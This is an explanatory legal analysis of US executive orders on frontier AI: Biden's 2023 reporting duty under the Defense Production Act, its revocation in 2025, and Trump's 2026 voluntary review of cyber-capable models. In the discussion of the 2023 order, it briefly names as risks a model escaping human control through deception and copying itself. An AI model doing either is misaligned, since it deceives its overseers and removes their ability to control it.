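# Executive orders on frontier AI that place no binding duties on developers

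## How executive orders differ from statutes and agency rules

An executive order is a signed, published directive from the president of the United States to the executive branch, the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Since 2023, presidents have used such orders to respond to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Joe Biden signed one in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It covers, among other things, models with advanced hacking abilities, and under it developers (the companies that train and release frontier models) may choose whether to give the government early access to them. The order places no binding duty on developers, meaning no requirement that the government can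 enforce with a legal penalty or a prohibition.

These orders place no binding duties on developers partly for political reasons, but the explanation starts with the law. A president can command officials by virtue of the office, but commanding a company requires either a statute (a law passed by Congress) or one of the few powers the Constitution gives the president directly.

### Whom an order commands

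Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order or gives the president a general power to issue one, but lawyers and courts accept that the power exists. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal overview for the Congressional Research Service, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked department heads for a "clear account" of their affairs.

An executive order has legal force only if the president draws on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the powers of the office, or on power that Congress has delegated. Orders based on the Constitution tend to concern the military or foreign relations. Harry Truman, for instance, invoked his role as commander in chief when he ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948. Few domestic orders rest on the Constitution alone. Richards cites a 1957 House committee study stating that the president has no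 authority over individual citizens and their rights except where the Constitution or a statute grants it. According to the study, executive orders usually affect private people only indirectly.

Presidents write executive orders in the first person to other officials, as the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order* explains, and usually open by invoking the authority that the Constitution and the laws vest in them. Trump's 2026 order opens this way and cites no particular statute as its basis. It hardly needs one, because wherever the order uses "shall" to assign a task, it assigns the task to an official or a government body. For example, it directs the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and the attorney general to prioritise certain prosecutions. When it describes companies' participation, it uses "would be able to".

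### Jackson's three categories and an imagined licence

The leading case on the limits of presidential power began with an order that did directly affect companies. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman directed the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that no statute or constitutional clause authorised the seizure. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion.

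Justice Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, according to what Congress had done about the subject. Suppose, for example, that a president orders that no developer may release a frontier model until the Commerce Department grants a licence.

The first category covers acts that Congress has authorised, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is greatest here, and anyone who challenges the act bears a heavy burden of persuasion. The imagined order would belong in this category if Congress passed a law on model licensing and told the president to run the scheme. Cases are harder when the order relies on an older statute that a president might try to stretch.

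One candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the act lets the president take a range of measures "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". But the measures must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so the act does not easily cover an American company that releases its own model to American users.

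The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the closest recent guide to how judges read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Trump had used the act to set tariffs, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the act. Six of the nine justices held that these words do not include a power to tax, and they treated the fact that no earlier president had found such a power in the act as strong evidence against it. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before reading a statute as granting power of great economic and political significance. The other three in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

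The tariff ruling is only a limited guide for AI. A lawyer defending the licence order would reply that the case was about taxation, a power that belongs to Congress, and that Congress did write "licenses" into the act. A lawyer attacking the order would ask which earlier president had used the act to control what an American company releases at home. The second argument looks stronger, at least for domestic releases. Still, a loss under one statute need not end a policy. Within hours of the tariff ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, in which Congress had capped such tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days.

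The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, is another possible legal basis for requiring licences. The president can use it to make companies put defence contracts first and to allocate materials, services and facilities. But before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the country cannot meet its defence needs in any other way. Requiring a licence for every public release of a model looks a lot like controlling general distribution, and it is hard to call a model scarce when millions of people can use it at once.

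Jackson's second category covers cases where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president then has only the independent powers of the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where authority may overlap with that of Congress. Long practice can support a claim of presidential power. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders that reserved public land, although no statute conferred the power, partly because presidents had issued at least 252 such orders and Congress had gone along with them. Presidents have no comparable history of issuing orders on software. The government once required licences for encryption programs, but it did so under a statute, the Arms Export Control Act. Even so, a programmer named Bernstein persuaded a federal district court in 1996 that software of this kind was protected speech.

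A president might appeal to national security instead, since the AI orders describe dangers to it. Jackson was not persuaded by the same argument in 1952. He doubted that the commander in chief of the army and navy was also commander in chief "of the country, its industries and its inhabitants", and he suspected that emergency powers would tend to "kindle emergencies".

In the third category, the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had provided three other ways for the government to take property and Truman had used none of them. Black noted in his opinion that Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947. The licence order would fall into this category if Congress had enacted a purely voluntary testing scheme, or perhaps if it had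 debated licensing and voted it down. A judge might even place it there by reading the civilian-market condition in the Defense Production Act as an implied refusal.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach the similar conclusion that Congress would have to pass new legislation before model releases could be licensed. They regard such licensing as sound policy, so they have no obvious motive to play down the president's powers. They allow that emergency powers might suffice in a true emergency. Even a statute could not authorise what the Constitution forbids, but they think a well-designed licensing scheme would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. In their reading, the amendment's protection of speech likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work.

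### Orders, statutes and rules compared

Agency rules fall between executive orders and statutes. An agency makes a rule under power Congress gave it by statute, usually after public notice and comment. Within the limits of that power, the rule binds companies much as a statute does. Kovacs's *Constraining the Statutory President* lists what agencies owe the public when they make binding decisions: notice, a chance to comment, serious consideration of the comments, and an explanation of the result. Courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and did not act arbitrarily.

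| | Executive order | Statute | Agency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The president | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | An agency, using power from a statute |
| Whom it can bind | Executive-branch officials; companies only where a statute or the Constitution supplies the power | Anyone within the constitutional reach of Congress | Anyone within the reach of the underlying statute |
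| How fast | At once on signature | Usually months or years | Usually months or years, because of notice and comment |
| What penalty | None of its own for companies | Whatever fines, prohibitions or prison terms Congress writes in | Whatever the underlying statute provides |
| How courts review it | Against the Constitution and the statute it relies on, usually in a suit against the officials who carry it out | Against the Constitution | For authority, procedure and arbitrariness, under the Administrative Procedure Act |
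| How it is undone | A new order, a court ruling, or an act of Congress unless the power is the president's alone | A later statute or a court ruling | A new rulemaking, a later statute or a court ruling |

The obvious attraction of an order is speed. John F. Kennedy set a procedure in 1962 for sending drafts through the budget office and the attorney general, but a president faces no consequences for skipping it, and presidents have done so for important orders. A successor can undo an order just as fast. George H. W. Bush ordered in 1992 that most federal contractors post a notice telling employees they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

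Congress rarely changes executive orders, because a president who agrees that an order should go can revoke it without legislation, and one who disagrees can veto the repeal. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified less than 4 percent of executive orders. Congress can also make an order last by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with a series of orders that imposed sanctions on Russia. After that, a president can lift the sanctions only by following the procedure in the statute.

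### Why challengers sue the agency

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them in court. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the act, so the act does not apply to the president. The act never mentions the president, and the justices would not presume that Congress had meant to include the president without saying so. Under this decision, which Kovacs thinks was wrong, a president who exercises power that comes purely from a statute does not have to give notice, take comments or explain the action as an agency would.

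In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts could not hear a challenge to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, partly because the president is not an agency. Opponents of the closure argued that the defence secretary and an independent commission had broken the procedures in a base-closure statute, for example by holding closed meetings. But the secretary and the commission had only made recommendations, which had no direct consequences, so there was no "final agency action" to review. The president made the final decision. The appeals court had treated the case as a constitutional review of that decision, but the majority held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Review was also unavailable because Congress had left the president discretion to approve or reject the list of closures.

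Courts can still review some presidential actions. In *Franklin*, the Supreme Court left constitutional claims open, and in *Dalton* it assumed that some claims that a president had exceeded a statute could proceed outside the Administrative Procedure Act. The 2026 tariff case fits that pattern, since small businesses and states won on the meaning of the statute even though Trump had set the tariffs personally, by order. That case turned on whether Congress had granted the power at all, whereas in *Dalton* it plainly had.

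Someone challenging an executive order can usually wait for an agency to carry it out and then sue the agency, because the president rarely takes the final step. H2O's *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, an entry in an open online casebook, notes in a question for students that a president almost always has to rely on agencies that are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act. When Trump ordered federal money withheld from "sanctuary" cities in 2017, Philadelphia sued over the attorney general's implementation of the order, which let the city use the act.

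A voluntary scheme is much harder to challenge in court. A developer that declines an invitation to show its model to the government faces no legal consequence, so it is hard to see what final agency action it could contest. This is an advantage of voluntary requests for a government that wants to act quickly. If officials started to punish refusals, a challenge would become easier.

### The standard closing clauses

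Executive orders usually end with stock provisions, and section 5 of Trump's 2026 order is typical. It requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". "Consistent with applicable law" means that the order does not permit agencies to break a statute. In practice, it also means that an agency that had no power over developers before the order still has none.

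Only Congress can provide money, so an executive order can direct an agency to build a testing programme that it may have no money to run. Congress sometimes withholds money deliberately to block an order without repealing it. Year after year, it barred spending on a legal examining unit that Franklin Roosevelt had created by executive order in 1943.

Another clause states that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States. If the agencies never design the framework for early access, or design it badly, neither developers nor citizens can sue to make them follow the order, though the president can press them and Congress can question them. The clause does not protect unlawful conduct, because someone harmed by an agency that exceeded its powers can rely on the statute or the Constitution rather than the order.

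Section 5 also preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Trump's order disclaims mandatory licensing under its frontier-model section, but an agency that could use a statute to put pressure on a developer before the order can still do so.

### The indirect routes to companies

An order can still change what companies do. It does so most strongly through delegated statutory power, when the president invokes a statute that binds companies and tells an agency to use it. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump found that meat and poultry met the criteria of the Defense Production Act and gave the agriculture secretary the power to make food companies perform certain contracts. Congress had created the companies' duty in the act, and the order put it into effect.

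Presidents also use orders to set terms for companies that sell to the government, which is a very large customer. Obama set a minimum wage for federal contractors this way in 2014. These terms apply only to companies that want government contracts, and they cannot conflict with other law. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

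Grants work similarly, except that the president has less authority over them because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress alone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on this in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) when it held the sanctuary-cities order unconstitutional. It applied Jackson's test and found the president's power at its lowest ebb. Trump's 2026 order is much milder in how it uses grants. It directs the budget office to look for existing grant money that could go to people who build AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

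Presidents can also tell prosecutors what to concentrate on. In section 4 of the same order, Trump directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under the federal laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. These acts were already crimes, and the section places no new duty on a developer whose model someone else misuses.

The remaining route is an invitation to cooperate, which Trump's order uses with developers. They may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the models go to other early users. An invitation is legally the weakest route, but its practical strength depends on what a developer thinks might follow a refusal. The government could respond through the other routes or use powers such as the "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose an export licence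 requirement on a single company.

### One reporting duty made three ways

Take a modest requirement: every developer of a frontier model must send the results of its safety tests to the Commerce Department before release.

A statute can impose a duty on developers, define which models it covers, set a deadline and attach a fine of, say, a million dollars for each day of delay. A developer that refuses to comply faces a government lawsuit. It can argue that its model falls outside the definition or that the requirement violates the Constitution, perhaps as compelled speech. It cannot challenge the statute for lack of public comment, as it could an agency rule. The duty remains in force under later presidents unless Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

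If the department makes the requirement by rule, it must first find a statute that lets it demand such information. It then publishes a proposal, reads the comments, and issues a final rule with reasons. It can impose only the fine that the statute allows, which may be small or nothing. Developers can sue, arguing that the statute does not authorize the rule, that the department ignored important objections, or that its reasoning was arbitrary. A later administration can withdraw the rule, but it must go through rulemaking again and give its own reasons. Mark and Scher worry most about how long this takes. AI may advance faster than an agency can write rules for it, and a rule that defines "frontier model" by one year's technology could be out of date when it takes effect.

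If a president signed an order with the sentence "Developers shall report their safety-test results", but had no authority for it from a statute or the Constitution, the sentence would not bind developers, and no official could lawfully fine one for ignoring it. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which concerned a presidential memorandum meant to give effect to a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Although presidents have the most power in foreign affairs, the Court held that the memorandum had no legal force because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president the power to make it binding.

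A careful White House lawyer would therefore never draft the sentence that way. The order could instead direct the department to invite reports, leaving developers to decide what, if anything, to send. Or it could direct the department to demand reports under a statute that already allows the demand. The strength of that duty, and how open it is to legal challenge, would then depend on how well the statute fits AI. Biden took the second approach in 2023, using the Defense Production Act.

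## The 2023 order: a reporting duty on developers and how it ended

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. At just under 20,000 words, it is the third-longest executive order on record. Nearly all of it consists of instructions to officials. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 separate deliverables, including seventeen reports and eleven proposed regulations.

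Section 4.2 is different because it reached companies as well as agencies. In it, Biden told the secretary of commerce to require developers of the largest models to report on them, and to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to identify and report certain foreign customers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) counts these as the order's only two principal categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies. The reporting requirement for developers was in effect for about a year, and the cloud rules never took effect.

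### The duty to report

Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act", but did not say which part of the Act he meant. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the legal powers a president might use on AI, concludes from the wording that it was mainly section 705. That section lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Barack Obama had delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012. Biden's reporting duty was binding because anyone who wilfully refuses a demand under section 705 risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

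The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, so a developer could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

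A developer had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and what physical and digital security protected them, since anyone who steals the weights has the model. Finally, it had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what it had done in response.

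The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy itself. Developers that had run no such tests had nothing to report. Twenty state attorneys general nevertheless read section 4.2 as making companies conduct tests to federal specifications. The text allows that reading once NIST's guidance existed, though it literally requires only results.

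Section 4.2 required developers to report test results but set no standard that a model had to pass. If tests showed that a model could walk a novice through making a pathogen, the developer had to tell the government but could release the model the next day without breaching the section. The section gave the secretary no power to delay a release or order changes. Officials might have intervened after learning of the results, but they would have had to find the authority elsewhere.

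Biden did not use the stronger allocation power in the Defense Production Act. LawAI suggests that a president might in theory use it for partial licensing, by directing scarce AI chips only to companies that met government requirements. But it calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and notes that no president has used the power since the end of the Cold War.

### The compute thresholds

Before training a model, a developer cannot know exactly what it will be able to do, so a duty to report planned models needs a test that developers can apply in advance. Biden's order used the amount of computation in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold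 was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

The order separately required companies, individuals and organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they did not train models. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

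The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. At full speed, the smallest reportable cluster would reach the general model threshold in

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum speed. At 40 percent of it, the same run would take 29 days. At full speed, a biological model would cross its own threshold on the same cluster in less than 17 minutes, and on a cluster one hundredth the size in about 28 hours. So a laboratory could have to report a biological model without owning a cluster close to the reportable size.

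Hardly any developers had crossed the general threshold when Biden set it. Almost a year later, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said that 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had required. The duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Like any such proxy, the interim threshold had a defect, since a developer that reached the same dangerous abilities with less computation would not have had to report. Biden told the secretary to update the conditions regularly, but this would have helped only if the department kept pace with the technology.

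### What companies reported

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of company that would have to respond. The department announced on social media that reporting had begun, but according to LawAI it had released no further details by July.

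The department confirmed in its September proposal that it had collected information through the survey, so the government used the duty at least once. It did not name the respondents or describe their answers. Section 705 makes such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Nobody outside the government can tell how complete or useful the answers were. Few models had reached 10^26 operations, so the answers probably dealt more with plans than with finished models.

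The September proposal came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys defence-related industries and administers export controls. It would have replaced the single survey with a continuing duty to report. Each quarter, a company would have to email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. A company planning a large run for August, for example, would have to give notice by April 15. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

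The bureau also proposed changing the thresholds. The network speed for clusters would rise from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and the machines would no longer have to be in a single data centre, so the rule would also cover a developer that spread its hardware over several sites. A separate survey would cover biological models.

The bureau estimated that all this would take the affected companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of the 15 companies. That is roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may well be low, but even several times as many hours would be a small burden for companies that can afford such training runs.

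### Could the Defense Production Act carry it?

The objections started before the first reports were due. In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said there was no national emergency on AI. At the March 2024 House hearing where Chilson testified, subcommittee chair Nancy Mace asked what handing over test results had to do with defence production. According to the House transcript, she called the use of the Act "executive overreach" and, "quite frankly, illegal". She also cited the twenty attorneys general.

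The emergency objection is the weakest, although it got the most attention. Chilson argued that the Act is an emergency power and that Biden had identified neither an emergency nor a date on which one would end. But section 705 contains no such condition. In the Mercatus Center policy brief *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025), a critic of the order, quotes another passage of the Act that refers to meeting defence requirements in peacetime as well as in an emergency. LawAI calls the objection legally dubious.

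Chilson's constitutional argument is not much stronger on its own. He said that only Congress can make laws and that it was considering dozens of AI bills at the time, but pending bills do not take away a power that Congress has already granted. An order that stays within a statute falls in the first of Justice Jackson's three categories, where the president's power is strongest. The order's constitutionality therefore depends on how much the statute authorizes.

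Mehra makes the better case against the order. She concedes that section 705 is broadly worded and would give a president significant discretion over reporting. However, the information has to serve "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, and the Act exists to secure goods and services for the national defence. She cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the 1996 case about contractors who replaced strikers, for the principle that a president must show a clear connection between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. She finds no such connection here, because AI was not in short supply and she thinks Biden was really gathering information for future regulation. Chilson similarly observed that the government normally uses section 705 to decide where to expand production, whereas a reporting burden on large models would, if anything, discourage it.

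The Commerce Department did not publish its full answer until the September 2024 proposal, more than ten months after the order. It argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already built AI into their products, and that dual-use foundation models could make those products much better. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models to decide whether to stimulate more development. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and whether they were secure, because the military could not depend on a model that an enemy could sabotage. Finally, adversaries might use similar models to attack the United States, and the government could prepare defence industries for this only if it knew what the models could do.

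Most of this seems sound where it concerns who is building what and how well they protect it. The Act defines "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which is wider than the phrase suggests. The last step is harder to justify. Almost any fact about a dangerous technology could help somebody prepare for its misuse, and if that is enough, section 705 has hardly any limit. A judge would probably ask which decision about industrial capacity depended on whether a model could copy itself.

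The duty was also unusual because Biden asked for reports "on an ongoing basis", with no end date. Earlier surveys under section 705 covered an industry at a single point in time, and LawAI notes that the bureau had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. According to LawAI, when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on business owners and workers. His non-binding objection suggests that even a president could find the power uncomfortably broad.

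Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, since complying might cost companies a lot and delay their products. That argument would have been hard to sustain, because compliance was estimated to take only 5,000 hours a year. Congress had also referred plainly to obtaining information, unlike in the 2026 tariff case, where the government had to derive a power to tax from the word "regulate".

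A single survey of developers looks well within the Act. The permanent quarterly duty was more open to legal challenge, particularly where it covered safety in general. The dispute was partly about Biden's stated reasons. Mehra would let a president use the same Act to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, which would demand more of a company than reporting does.

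Nobody asked a court to decide the question. LawAI knew of no lawsuit by July 2024, and after reading the public comments on the September proposal, it thought a challenge unlikely. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. Biden's allies in Congress offered a more practical defence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they applauded the president for writing rules when lawmakers had failed to. The Defense Production Act has remained part of the debate. When Lawfare later considered whether a president could order the vetting of models, it shortlisted three statutes and quickly dismissed all but this one.

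### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer can rent computing power from an American cloud provider instead of owning a large cluster or smuggling chips out of the United States. Biden addressed this in the rest of section 4.2, using a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015.

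Biden was building on a policy of Trump's. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office that term, Trump issued an order under the same emergency to address foreign hackers who rent American servers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Under the AI provisions Biden added, providers would also have to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, and make foreign resellers of their services check identities and send in the same reports.

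Biden told the secretary to "require" reports from developers but to "propose regulations" for cloud companies, so a cloud company would have no duty until the department had taken comments and issued a final rule.

The department published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on January 29, 2024. Each provider would collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address from every prospective customer, and verify the identity of the foreign ones. For companies, the check would extend to the people who really control them, including anyone with at least a 25 percent stake. Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account, and certify every year that they had updated their procedures.

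If a foreign laboratory had rented servers through a reseller in a third country and started a training run above the threshold, the reseller would have had to report the run to the American provider, which would have passed the report on to the department. If the provider had evidence that the reseller was not checking identities, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. A provider that knew or should have known about such a run and failed to report it could have faced civil or criminal penalties under the emergency powers statute. These obligations were much heavier than those on developers, who mainly had to describe their own work, because cloud companies would have had to investigate their customers and sometimes turn them away.

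The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the proposed rule had "fatal flaws" and would harm users' privacy and national security. During an earlier consultation on Trump's order, some commenters had warned that competent hackers would get around identity checks, and others that foreign customers would switch to providers outside the United States.

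Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the proposal's identity checks, despite their limitations, as an important step against a pressing risk. But they advised the department to delay the reports on AI training until allied countries agreed to complementary rules. This distinction seems right, because if only American providers had to report training runs, a foreign developer with something to hide could rent computing power in an allied country instead. The reports would then mostly cover customers who did not mind being reported.

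### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation was one item in a longer list, section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order.

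The reporting duty on developers lapsed immediately because the Commerce Department was no longer instructed to demand reports and had never finished the rule that would have kept the duty in force without that instruction. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the September proposal as unfinished in mid-November 2024. If the department had issued a final rule in time, ending the duty would have required another rulemaking.

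The instruction to survey developers ended in January 2025, along with the expectation of regular reports. Section 705 and Obama's 2012 delegation to the Commerce Department did not change, so the department could still send developers another survey if the president or the secretary wanted one.

The revocation removed the order that called for the cloud proposal's reports on AI training, but it left in place Trump's 2021 order, the basis for the proposal's identity checks on foreign customers. In March 2025, more than a year after the proposal, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the whole rule as proposed and not enacted, and no cloud company had come under the duty.

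Agency guidance remains in place after a president revokes the order that prompted it, until someone withdraws or replaces it. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its Biden-era instructions on how agencies should use and buy AI. NIST's 2024 guide to managing the risks of generative AI stayed available. Companies had always been free to ignore it, so the revocation made little legal difference to them.

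The AI Safety Institute also survived the revocation, because Biden's order had not created it or even mentioned it. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST in November 2023 to help with the testing work. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. These agreements went further than the reporting duty in one respect, because government staff could test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its own tests. The companies entered into the agreements voluntarily, so no executive order was needed.

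So the voluntary testing continued after the change of president, while the compulsory reporting ended. This was partly the new administration's choice, since it could have closed the institute or let the agreements lapse. Instead, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it kept testing models under agreements with developers.

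## The 2026 order: a voluntary review of frontier models

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 builds on the kind of voluntary testing that outlasted Biden's order. It takes up three pages of the Federal Register and gives the central role to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). In April, the developer Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. Trump signed the order without a ceremony, twelve days after he called off the signing of an earlier draft that included a 90-day review.

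### Which risks the order names

In section 1, Trump writes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but he does not list them. He goes on to mention external threats to information systems and the theft of American intellectual property, and promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Only "advanced cyber capabilities" trigger anything later in the order. The word "safety" never appears in the White House's text. "Risk" appears once, in "insider-risk", which refers to the risk that people with access to a developer's model might leak or misuse it.

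Biden's order gave automated hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as examples of dangers. Trump's order kept automated hacking and dropped the other two. The review would therefore not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

James Sanders, who annotated the order for the Center for a New American Security (2026), a think tank, pointed out that it leaves out biological risks. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that the government should also look at weapons-related abilities and at models that speed up AI research autonomously. Otherwise, Bearman said, officials may not see other dangers before they materialise.

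In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), Nitansha Bansal thought the administration was right to concentrate on cyber abilities because the risks are more immediate. That is a reasonable case for testing those abilities first, but the order contains no later stage for the other risks. The administration took up one of them separately, in an accord with several companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to announce a process for monitoring whether their models access computer systems in unexpected ways.

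### Whom each provision commands

The order assigns tasks to many officials. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calculates them from the date of signature.

| Provision | Who "shall" act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of systems used for intelligence and military purposes | July 2 |
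| 2(b) | Secretary of War (the defence secretary) | Prioritise the defence of the department's own systems | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Secretary of homeland security | Issue directives to civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools | July 2 |
| 2(d) | Treasury secretary | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | July 2 |
| 2(e) | Director of the budget office | Determine whether any grant programme has money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | July 2 |
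| 2(f) | Director of the personnel office | Expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | August 1 |
| 3 | Secretaries of the Treasury, war and homeland security | Develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework | August 1 |
| 4 | Attorney general | Prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers | None |

The second column lists no developers, and even the commands to officials often require little. An instruction to "prioritize" sets no level of security that a system has to reach. The budget director completes the grants task by finding out whether money exists, even if none does.

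The only instrument with "binding" in its name, the Binding Operational Directive, binds civilian agencies and not private companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues these directives, and agencies frequently write them into their contracts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer that sells to the government might therefore take on new security obligations, but only as a contractor.

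CISA is also supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". Vivek Chilukuri, another annotator for the Center for a New American Security, doubted that many of these institutions could keep up with the flaws such a model would find, since some have barely adopted the security practices of a decade ago.

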